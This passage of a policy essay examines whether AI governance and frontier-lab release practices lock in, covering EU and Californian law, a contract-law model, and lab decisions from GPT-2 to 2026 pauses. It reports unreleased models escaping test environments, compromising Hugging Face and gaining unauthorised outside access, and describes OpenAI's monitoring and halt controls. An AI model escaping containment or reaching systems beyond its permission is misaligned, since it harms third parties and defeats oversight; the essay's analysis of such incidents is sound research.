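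The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The main group of these duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. A second group, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, will now apply from 2 August 2028. In its proposal, the European Commission cited its programme to strengthen competitiveness and lighten the burden of regulation.

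The same law made the AI Act stricter in other respects. It banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Both bans start on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Orrick reports that the law also expanded the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office.

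A major law therefore changed in both directions within about eight months of the proposal, which a simple account of legal lock-in does not predict. Pierson's point about politicians' short time horizons may help explain the delay. By his argument, rules persist when changing them costs money now and helps later. Here, companies had not yet paid most of the costs of complying, so keeping to the timetable was the expensive choice in the short run.

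The Omnibus is weaker evidence about rules that companies already follow, because its main postponement concerned duties that had not yet begun. The duties on general-purpose models had applied for almost a year when the Omnibus took effect. The EU had found it easier still to give up a law it had not passed. In February 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have changed how courts handle evidence about AI. This suggests that rules become harder to remove as they move from proposal to adoption and then into daily use. But the rules also differ in other ways, including how many companies they affect. Many more companies use high-risk systems than train frontier models, so more companies could ask for a delay.

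Governments can sometimes reverse an established practice faster than a market could, because they can order everyone to change at once. Pierson's example is Britain's adoption of the metric system, where the main difficulty was getting people to switch at the same time. Pierson doubts that governments can reverse a practice as easily when switching itself is expensive.

### Outdated tests and protected incumbents

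A law can lock in a practice that later proves inadequate. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations to produce today, and better methods halve that amount every year, then in two years a developer could produce it with half the law's threshold, in a model the law doesn't cover.

California's legislature anticipated this problem, noting in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may also become dangerous and need further legislation. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. According to the California State Assembly, lawmakers removed that power to satisfy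 opponents. This attempt to limit the law also made it harder to update.

The framework duties in these two American laws do not specify a particular test, so a developer can replace a weak test without waiting for a new statute. But California's law could still help keep a weak test in use, because it requires each large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If most companies rely on the same poor test of a model's knowledge of biology, a developer can cite that consensus when it uses the test too.

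The EU code tries to avoid this by calling for frameworks at the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. That standard should rise as research improves. But somebody has to decide what counts as state of the art, and Pierson's argument about slow learning applies to that decision. If a test misses a danger that causes no accident for several years, regulators may see no reason to question the test.

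The other common worry is that rules favour large companies. A framework that costs $2 million a year to maintain would take 0.4% of revenue at a company earning $500 million, but 20% at one earning $10 million. To address this, California exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from the framework requirement, though those that train frontier models must still publish basic information about the models and report serious incidents.

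The exemption protects newcomers but somewhat weakens safety, because a company with little revenue can raise enough money to train a powerful model. Large developers may still have an advantage that no exemption removes, because lawmakers based the framework on those developers' existing practice and its categories already suit the way they work.

### Two legal rules from the same conditions

Courts can also create rules that depend on history. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) gives a formal model of how this might happen in contract law. In the model, a company sells AI-produced work and promises that capable people oversee it. Clients can't verify this, so the company agrees to pay them a multiple of their loss if the work fails. A large enough multiple shows that the company is capable, because a company without real oversight could not afford the promise.

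A promise to pay more than the loss is worth little if courts won't enforce it. Since a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision, English courts have been able to enforce such a payment if it is in proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that a court will either enforce the highest multiple of the loss the law allows, taken as four in England, or award only the loss. The court chooses the higher payment only if such promises would distinguish capable companies, which depends on how much people expect courts to enforce.

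For a given type of case, the lowest expected multiple at which the promise works is

1 / (θ(1 − s))

where θ is the chance of proving a failure, and s is the proportion by which that chance falls because the AI that checks the work makes the same mistakes as the AI that produced it. If θ is 0.85 and s is 0.4, the multiple has to be at least 1.96. If F(m) is the share of cases in which an expected multiple of m is high enough, the next expected multiple is

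1 + 3F(m)

If people fully update their expectations each period, then with Bauer's figures for England an expected multiple of 2 rises to 2.38, 3.12 and 3.98, then settles at 4. An expected multiple of 1.6 falls to 1.23 and then to 1. The tipping point is about 1.77, so two countries with identical conditions can end up with different rules because their courts started on opposite sides of it.

The model's fold points occur where the average multiple that cases require is 1.66 and 3.05. Both rules are stable between these values, a range that includes the English version's average of 2.13. The average rises as failures become harder to prove or as companies use more similar AI systems. Above 3.05, the higher rule collapses and courts award only the loss.

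Restoring the higher rule is harder than these two numbers imply. It would return automatically only if the average fell below 1.66, but Bauer shows that this would require some failures to be certain to be proved, which the model excludes. The rule could therefore return only if expectations shifted, either by chance or through a deliberate step such as an appeal court's ruling or an official model contract. A temporary shock can also have a permanent effect. In one simulation, companies lose insurance and can pay at most 1.5 times the value of a contract. The higher rule recovers if the insurance returns after one period, but not if it returns after three.

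These results don't show that English courts behave this way. Bauer knows of no judgment on whether keeping skilled people behind an AI system counts as a legitimate interest, and one ruling that it doesn't would remove the second stable rule in that country. The maximum of four comes from a dispute over interest charges on late payment, in which the court accepted a rate four times the normal one. The mix of cases comes from values Bauer chose in an earlier paper, and other reasonable choices move the tipping point to anywhere between 1.62 and 2.20.

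The existence of two stable rules also depends on the assumption that courts enforce the highest multiple whenever they accept the client's interest. Bauer notes that if courts enforced only the multiple people had expected, the tipping point would disappear. A computer-checked proof shows that expectations below the tipping point stay there under the model's rules. It doesn't show that those rules describe real courts, and the check doesn't cover the fold values. Lawyers might also escape the lock-in by writing contracts in a form that the penalty rule doesn't cover.

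Bauer, who runs a compliance firm and declares that interest, proposes ways to test the model. If the model is right, English courts should nearly always enforce the higher payment for some families of contract clauses and almost never for others, even where the underlying conditions are similar. Finding similar rates of enforcement for similar clauses would count against it.

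## What the record from 2019 to 2026 shows

Bauer's test for English courts is to look for similar cases with very different outcomes. The same test works for AI developers. Since 2019 they have made enough public decisions about releasing and withholding models for a rough check of whether their practices behave like a system with two stable states or simply follow risk and profit.

### Three signs of two stable states

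If developers only weigh a model's danger against what it would earn, their practices should change roughly in proportion to the danger and the earnings, and change back when those change back. A bistable industry would behave differently in three ways.

Its practices would sometimes shift abruptly after a small change in conditions, as when the restrictive practice in the earlier model collapsed after its cost rose from 0.60 to 0.64. An abrupt shift after a large change is not evidence of lock-in, because a sudden leap in model capabilities would also cause one in a developer that simply adjusts its practices to the current risk.

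An industry with two stable states would also tighten and loosen its practices at different thresholds. For instance, it might restrict models when the danger rises above 60 on some scale but not relax the restrictions until the danger falls below 40. Such a gap would be evidence of hysteresis but not of feedback between rivals, because sunk costs can also create one, as Dixit showed.

Bistable groups could follow different practices under similar conditions. Testing for this requires comparing separate groups, or one group at different dates. Rivals that strongly influence one another should end up with the same practices, so if two of them behave differently in the same month, they probably have different businesses or beliefs.

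### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for nine months. It published larger and larger versions during 2019 and the full model that November, reporting that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Outsiders had pushed for the full release. One AI publication argued in an open letter that the model's importance outweighed its risks, according to Fortune (2025). Other developers didn't consistently copy OpenAI's caution. In September 2019, Salesforce published in full CTRL, a language model slightly larger than GPT-2.

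OpenAI's account of the decision has changed since then. In a 2025 post on safety, the company argued that its fears of misuse had been overblown, partly because some staff expected human-level AI to arrive in one leap. Miles Brundage, its former policy lead, accused it of rewriting its history. The dispute is a reason for caution about any company's explanation of why it held a model back, especially one given years later.

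In June 2020 OpenAI offered the next model, GPT-3, only through its own servers, with a waiting list that lasted until November 2021. OpenAI gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, few outsiders could run such a large model, and it could respond to misuse. AI21 Labs and Cohere launched similar paid services in 2021, while the volunteer group EleutherAI published its models' weights. Safety and profit both favoured hosted access, so its spread is weak evidence that developers copied one another.

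The launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is the best candidate for a tipping point. Google had kept its chatbot, LaMDA, largely private since 2021. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the first version of Claude by about six months because it wasn't sure how safe the new technology was. Both companies changed course within four months of ChatGPT's launch. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4, and Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public a week later.

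Chatbots had not become much safer in those four months, but ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted one. Expected revenue from a release had risen so sharply that a company indifferent to its rivals' norms might have released one too. Later events don't settle the matter either. None of these companies has gone back to keeping its chatbots private, but demand for them has persisted.

The race didn't remove all restraint. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and held it for about seven months before releasing it, even while ChatGPT was becoming famous.

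### Meta's open weights

Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023 only to researchers who applied for it, and somebody leaked the weights within about a week. In July, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. The leak may have weakened the case for withholding Llama 2's weights.

But Meta also had commercial reasons. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) uses the term "strategic market openness" for the motives of companies that give away models that were extremely expensive to build. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it gave up much less income by publishing weights than OpenAI would have. In *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, which accompanied its safety framework in February 2025, Meta emphasised the public benefits, arguing that open models let more people compete, help the United States stay ahead,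 and allow outsiders to assess the models.

By July 2025 Meta was less certain about open release. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and the company released few new Llama models in the months that followed. But DeepSeek and Alibaba kept publishing their models, and OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss a week after Zuckerberg's statement.

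Capable open and closed models have existed side by side for years. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) compared the top-scoring open-weight models on a Stanford leaderboard in early 2025, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3, with two closed models, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two groups differed less in practice than their labels suggest, because running either open model on one's own machines took at least $200,000 worth of graphics chips.

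### How safety frameworks spread and changed

OpenAI adopted its first safety framework on 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic became the first company to publish one. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI's framework limited the development and deployment of models according to their level of risk. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and by December 2025 twelve companies had frameworks. Imitation may explain the first few, but many of the others were published to meet a deadline. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month.

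Later frameworks were often less demanding, so publishing a framework became normal faster than committing to halt development or deployment. The three frameworks that METR compared in August 2024 all set capability thresholds and conditions for halting both. Of the nine companies that METR had added by December 2025, six set thresholds, six gave conditions for halting deployment, and five gave conditions for halting development.

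The early adopters also kept rewriting their frameworks. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company allowed six months of improvements to a model before a full reassessment, up from three, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025 it decided that one of its security standards need not protect against sophisticated insiders, because it judged that the threats behind the standard didn't depend much on theft by a few employees. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. OpenAI also narrowed its rules that spring, removing persuasion from the severe risks tracked in its *Preparedness Framework* and leaving it to its other policies.

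The largest revision came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in version 3.0 of its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The new version requires Anthropic to report regularly on the risks of its models and set public goals for reducing them, though it does not treat the goals as firm commitments.

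In it, Anthropic also promises to act if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then match their precautions and delay its own models until it can. A developer would behave this way in a coordination game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know whether the condition applies, so the promise may never be clearly tested.

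GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI, at least, has mostly kept or strengthened its commitments. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to meet Californian and European rules, but kept its older framework as the basis for practices that go beyond the law. In August it began to make that framework stricter.

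Anthropic's later amendments strengthened some safeguards and weakened others. In April it clarified that it might pause even where the policy doesn't require it, and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors, the power to ask for outside reviews of its risk reports. In July it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see the complete reports, and set a minimum of 200 employees instead. The policy's text is not locked in, since the company changes it every month or two, although its actual safety practices may be harder to change.

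### A restricted model and its public successor

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic attributed the decision to a large increase in capabilities. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software, and that only participants in a defensive programme called Project Glasswing could use it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) describes the aim as giving the software industry time to prepare.

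Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, 63 days later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it has safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. It was also 60% cheaper, at $10 per million input tokens instead of $25. Anthropic kept a companion model, Mythos 5, for selected partners. *Behold Mythos!* describes it as trained for alignment but not designed for safe general use.

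A developer responding only to the current level of risk could have made both of these abrupt decisions. Suppose the risk from misuse of the model was 80 out of 100 without safeguards, and Anthropic would accept up to 40 throughout. In April its filters could remove only a quarter of the risk, leaving 60, so it withheld the model. By June they could remove 60%, leaving 32, so it released it. Hysteresis would mean that, once Anthropic had started restricting the model, it required a lower remaining risk than it would have accepted at the outset. Anthropic hasn't published a measure that would allow this comparison.

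The episode does show that a restrictive decision can be short-lived. Anthropic put a far more capable model on sale after nine weeks, compared with the nine months OpenAI took to publish all of GPT-2.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped the research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let the runs resume case by case as it improved security. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have critical hacking abilities.

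On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face incident and Astra as reasons, and described "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security work.

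OpenAI also extended its monitoring. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they must now pause the activity that caused it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated the model's abilities.

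By 1 September OpenAI was sure that Astra had critical hacking ability, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Path to Astra* rated it as the company's first model at that level. OpenAI then released Astra with stronger safeguards, much as Anthropic had done with Fable 5. OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic's example, but its own framework already required such safeguards.

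OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, argued that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it, and called a fully rigorous safety case something to aim for.

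In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection. If a model gets online anyway, the job stops automatically, and OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

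Other developers had reported similar trouble by August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems after staff accidentally connected them to the internet, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions an incident at Meta. OpenAI was the first to respond with a pause. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company later said pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

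### Anthropic slows down alone

Anthropic unilaterally slowed its development nine months after writing that it could not commit to pausing on its own. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

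Dropping a promise to pause therefore didn't stop Anthropic from pausing. But the promise would have given outsiders more reason to expect restraint in advance, and without it the company is free to speed up as well as slow down. It is too early to know how rivals will respond.

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The report drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies.

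Keeping the best models inside a few companies would be the most restrictive release practice since the start of the race, but it would not necessarily be safe. Unreleased models caused the Hugging Face incident, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The companies would also have far more capable tools than everyone else.

### Scoring the episodes

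| Episode | Abrupt shift after a small change | Different thresholds for tightening and loosening | Different practices under similar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2019–2021 | No | Unknown | Weak evidence, since the developers had different aims |
| Release race after ChatGPT, 2022–2023 | Possible, but expected revenue also jumped | Unknown, since demand never fell | Possible, since Google kept a similar chatbot private before the race |
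| Meta's Llama models, 2023–2026 | No | Unknown | Weak evidence, since Meta has a different business |
| Spread of frameworks, 2023–2025 | No, a deadline explains the burst | Unknown | No |
| Revisions of frameworks, 2024–2026 | No | No sign, since changes went both ways | Weak evidence |
| Mythos Preview and Fable 5, 2026 | No, capability also jumped | No sign | No |
| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | No, serious incidents came first | Possible, since new controls outlasted the pauses | Weak evidence, since the incidents differed |
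| Anthropic's delay, 2026 | No | Too early to know | Too early to know |

No episode clearly shows any of the three signs. OpenAI's new controls come closest to showing different thresholds, because its pauses ended but the internet ban and extra reviews remained. However, OpenAI is still training models with the abilities that worried it in August, so it has the same reason to keep the controls as it had to introduce them. Keeping them would be hysteresis if the danger had passed.

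Comparing countries may be the best way to find different practices under similar conditions. Leading Chinese developers mostly publish their weights, while leading American ones mostly offer hosted access. The two groups have largely separate staff, investors and governments, so each could have settled into its own norm. But they also face different conditions. A Chinese company may find it hard to persuade foreign businesses to send data to its servers, and publishing weights avoids that problem. The contrast is also weakening, now that DeepSeek has written down conditions for withholding weights.

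The events of 2026 are some evidence against very strong feedback. When L is 8, the cost of restraint is 0.5 and the industry is in its permissive state, each developer has about a 2% chance of being restrictive in any period. If six developers decided independently, at least two would be restrictive in the same period only about 0.6% of the time. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down within a few months of each other. Either the feedback is weaker than in this example or something changed for both companies at once, perhaps their models' hacking abilities.

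But a pause is a smaller step than a new release practice. OpenAI resumed training after each of its pauses and released Astra to the public. A stable permissive practice would recover from a small disturbance in this way. However, the new controls suggest that OpenAI did not fully return to its earlier practice.

### Explanations that don't need lock-in

Greater capability explains much of what happened in 2026, but it explains the earlier years poorly. OpenAI withheld GPT-2, which could write a few coherent paragraphs, and four years later it sold access to GPT-4. Release became more permissive as models became more capable. Capability can explain this only if something else also changed, such as developers' estimates of the danger or the profits from release.

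Security incidents explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses well, but not why Anthropic delayed pretraining in November or restricted Mythos Preview, a restriction it attributed to the model's abilities.

Commercial interest can explain GPT-3's hosted access, the rush after ChatGPT and Meta's free models. The pauses are harder to explain this way, because OpenAI and Anthropic gave up time in a market where customers move quickly to the best model. A cynical reader could see Project Glasswing as good marketing, because withholding a model advertises how powerful it is, but halting training after a break-in at another company has much less obvious marketing value.

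Public pressure has changed direction. In 2019 critics pressed OpenAI to release a model, but by 2026 some of the strongest pressure came from employees who wanted their companies to hold models back. This pressure may not be a separate cause from the summer's incidents. Axios reported that the incidents had worried researchers across the industry, so they could have influenced companies partly through their staff.

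Risk, incidents and revenue together explain the direction of nearly every change. Rivals still matter, because a competitor's release affects how much a developer loses by delaying its own. But none of these changes requires rivals' influence to be strong enough to create two stable states.

### What a proper test would need

Eight episodes are very little evidence, and they are not independent. Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper and later ran Anthropic when it delayed Claude and withheld Mythos Preview. OpenAI's two pauses followed related failures a few months apart. Every episode after 2022 took place in the market that ChatGPT created.

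Treating shifts that share a cause as independent can greatly overstate the evidence for bistability. Suppose an abrupt shift is 1.5 times as likely in a bistable industry as in one that follows risk and profit, and that we initially consider both equally likely. Seven independent shifts would raise the probability of bistability to 94%. If the seven had only two underlying causes, the probability would be 69%.

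Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all changed their early release practices, which rules out the claim that such practices can't be changed. The record can't show how developers would behave if competition eased, or what would have happened if OpenAI had never launched ChatGPT or nobody had leaked LLaMA.

A better test would start with a list of every frontier model, including those never released. For each one, researchers would need the date training finished, the dates when staff, partners and the public first had access, and the safety test results. Companies usually announce the date of public access but often don't disclose the earlier dates. Without those, researchers can't distinguish a developer that spent four months on testing from one that finished training four months later.

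Researchers would also need a common measure of the danger that remains after safeguards, taken both when a developer restricts a model and when it relaxes the restriction. Estimates of the revenue lost to each delay would help separate commercial pressure from imitation, as would internal records of whether a rival's release changed a decision. A trusted auditor could examine those records without publishing them. New developers deserve particular attention because their choices help distinguish feedback between rivals from sunk costs.

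The most informative event would be a temporary one that affected only some developers, such as a six-month rule in one country that required outside testing before release. If the practice were locked in, developers would keep using outside tests after the rule lapsed. Suppose 80% of later releases would be tested if the practice were locked in, and 40% if it weren't. Seven or more tested releases out of ten would then be a reasonable sign of lock-in, because that result would occur 88% of the time with lock-in and about 5% of the time without it.

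Those ten releases would have to be independent. If they came from three companies that each made one decision and stuck to it, the study would have only three observations. All three companies would keep the tests 51% of the time with lock-in and 6% of the time without it, so the study would miss lock-in about half the time. Researchers would probably need to combine several such events and include smaller developers as well as the few at the frontier.

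## Changing an established practice

A temporary rule, such as six months of compulsory outside testing, has a lasting effect only if it moves developers from one stable state to another before it lapses. In the earlier model, with L = 8 and a cost of restraint of 0.5, this means raising the share of restrictive developers from about 2%, its level in the permissive state, past the tipping point of 50%.

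### Ways out of a stable state

The most direct way to change an established practice is for enough developers to switch at once. A campaign that raises the share of restrictive developers to 55% succeeds, because the others then follow. If it reaches only 45%, it fails, and almost all developers are soon permissive again. Those who joined the failed campaign may still favour restraint, but too few others practise it to make it worthwhile.

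A government could instead lower the cost of restraint, for example by subsidising tests or fining developers that skip them. A temporary cut below the fold point of 0.37 can work, as a similar one did in Romero's experiment, but it has to last long enough for developers to respond. If the cost drops to 0.3, the restrictive share reaches 41% after four periods and 70% after five. If the cost returns to 0.5 after four periods, the share falls back, but if it returns after five, the share keeps rising to 98%.

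Developers may also change without a campaign or a subsidy if they all start to expect a change. In the model, they respond to what others did in the last period. If they instead acted on a forecast, and all expected 60% of developers to be restrictive, 69% would choose restraint, which is more than they expected. If they all expected 40%, only 31% would. A single believable announcement could therefore be enough to change the practice, but an unconvincing one would disappoint the developers who acted on it.

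Temporary measures have no lasting effect if there is only one stable state, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Committed minorities

A developer that keeps a practice regardless of what others do has much more influence than one that joins a campaign and then reconsiders. If 15% of the developers in the model never give up restraint, few others join them, and the total share practising restraint settles at about a quarter. If 20% are committed, that share passes 50% in the eighth period and ends at about 98%. The threshold for shifting most of the industry is about 16%, compared with 50% for a campaign whose members reconsider after one period. But the committed developers lose money until enough others join, and if they give up early, the industry returns to where it started.

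*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired players each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who had secretly agreed to always use the same alternative name.

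In five groups, the committed minority made up at most 21% of the members, and it failed every time. A few ordinary players tried the new name but eventually went back to the old one, and by the last round an average of only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name. In the other five groups, the minority made up 25% to 31%, and most of the ordinary players adopted its name. In one pair of groups, one extra person made the difference between failure and success.

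Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal threshold. Their players had no reason to prefer either name, and they lost nothing by switching once their partners had switched. Two of six companies would exceed 25%, but they would be asking their rivals to accept delays and lost sales as well as a new convention.

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied a norm that becomes harmful over time. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. The students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then the payoffs changed for one person after another until everyone would have been better off with green. If two paired players chose different colours, both paid a penalty, which was larger for the player whose colour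 was less popular.

If b is the benefit of choosing the colour one prefers and p is the maximum penalty, the share of green players at which green becomes the better choice is

1/2 − b/(2p)

This threshold is 43% when the benefit is 14% of the maximum penalty, and 30% when the benefit is 40% of it. The researchers expected groups to abandon blue when the threshold was below about 35%, because a few people would then be willing to switch first. They tested nine versions of the game, with six groups in each.

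| Version of the game | Threshold | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of which colour players preferred | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about what most people preferred | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
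| Reward for the first to change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Immediate information about others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The poll showed players that most of the others also wanted to leave blue, without changing anyone's payoffs. *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, VoxEU's summary of this research, explains that this can matter because it is hard to tell from people's behaviour whether they support a norm or are merely stuck with it.

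Players who could set the penalty themselves raised it over time, especially after losing a lot to a mismatch. This protected them from the losses of a transition but kept the harmful norm in place. Seeing immediately how many others were still choosing blue also discouraged players from switching first. Frontier developers, who follow one another's releases closely, may have the same problem.

With only six groups in each version, the difference between three successes and five could easily be chance, though the difference between none and five is more convincing. The experiment also has the same limitation as Romero's, since every player preferred the new norm by the end. In a group with less agreement, the same measure could do harm. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) describes a model in which the same intervention can tip a norm, have little effect or cause a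 backlash, depending on how burdensome the change is and how people feel about others doing better or worse than they do.

### A pledge that waits for others

*A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that whoever changes first often loses out, even when everyone has reason to change. In the game used in *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms*, a player who adopts the new norm alone gets 20 points, compared with 100 for keeping the old one. A conditional pledge avoids this loss because nobody has to act until enough others have promised to do the same.

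Suppose there are six developers and the cost of restraint is 0.6. As in the earlier model, a restrictive developer's payoff is the share of developers who are restrictive minus this cost, and a permissive developer's payoff is 0. Each restrictive developer's payoff is therefore −0.10 if three developers practise restraint, 0.07 if four do, 0.23 if five do and 0.40 if all six do.

Each developer is now invited to sign a promise to put its models through three months of outside testing. The promise takes effect only once at least four of the six have signed. A developer that doubts its rivals can sign safely, because no testing starts if only three sign, and every signatory gains if four or more do. A threshold of three would be a mistake, because three signatories would have to start testing at a loss.

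The pledge is harder to agree on if a developer can profit from staying out. Suppose a developer earns 0.40 if it joins with the other five, but 0.50 if it alone stays out and takes customers from its restrained rivals. It would rather stay out. The pledge could take effect only if all six sign, so that nobody can benefit from staying out, but then every developer has a veto. If each has an independent 90% chance of signing, all six sign only 53% of the time, while at least four sign 98% of the time.

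Signatories also need a way to catch cheats. Suppose all six have signed, and one can gain an extra 0.30 by secretly skipping the tests for one period. If the others find out, the pledge ends, and the cheat loses 0.40 in each remaining period. With nine periods left, the loss is 3.60, so a cheat expects to lose more than it gains if the chance of detection is above about 8%. With one period left, the chance has to be above 75%. In the last period, a cheat who is caught loses nothing. A pledge with a fixed end date therefore needs either fines or a decision on renewal well before that date.

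An auditor may find it easier to measure computing power than to judge the quality of a company's tests. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to research on making its models more capable. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

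OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Developers would commit not to cross the limits until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help but warn that companies could game the measure. For example, a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and that model would presumably predict ordinary text badly.

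A pledge also has to specify what happens when a developer leaves. If exactly four developers have signed, each knows that leaving would end the pledge and its own gains. If all six have signed, one can leave and earn 0.50 while the other five continue. A larger membership therefore protects the pledge against a single failure but makes leaving on purpose more tempting.

Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' precautions is a conditional pledge with a very high threshold, because one secretive company could prevent it from taking effect.

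### Joint slowdown proposals in 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development because, they wrote, each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Like the poll in Andreoni's experiment, the statement shows that many people want the option of slowing down, but it doesn't commit their employers to anything.

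On 12 September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). If developers were in a coordination game and believed one another, such statements could have been enough to change their expectations. But the leaders had not agreed on a threshold, a start date or a way to check that anyone had slowed down.

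Six days later, four AI subscribers sued the four companies under antitrust law. They argue that an agreement to slow progress makes subscriptions less valuable, and they cite the July statement as evidence that coordination had begun before September. They object to private agreements among rivals, which is what a conditional pledge would be. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports, to companies asking the government for regulation. The suit therefore gives companies a reason to prefer legislation, even if the companies eventually win.

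Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between companies, or at least make them possible. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A joint slowdown could preserve the leader's position, so a company's support for one doesn't prove that the public would benefit.

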